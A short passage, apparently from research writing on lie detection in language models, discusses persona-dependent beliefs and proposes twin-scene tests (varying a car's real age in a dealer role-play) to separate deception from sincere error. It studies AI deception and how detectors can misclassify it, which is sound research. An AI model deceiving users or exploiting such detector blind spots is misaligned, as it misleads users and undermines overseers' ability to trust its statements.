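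Contradictions between conversations still don't prove that a model is lying. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that if taking on a persona can change what a model represents as true, a model that contradicts itself may have different beliefs in different contexts, and a lie detector that assumes one fixed set of beliefs would misclassify it. In the Olympics example, a user gets a misleading answer although no character is deceiving anyone. To test whether the dealer is lying, the researcher could again use twin scenes, changing the car's real age in the prompt while keeping everything that A has heard the same. If the car is three years old, a deceiving dealer has nothing to hide and should be willing to show A the papers, whereas a dealer who sincerely believes that every car on the lot is three years old would behave the same in both scenes.
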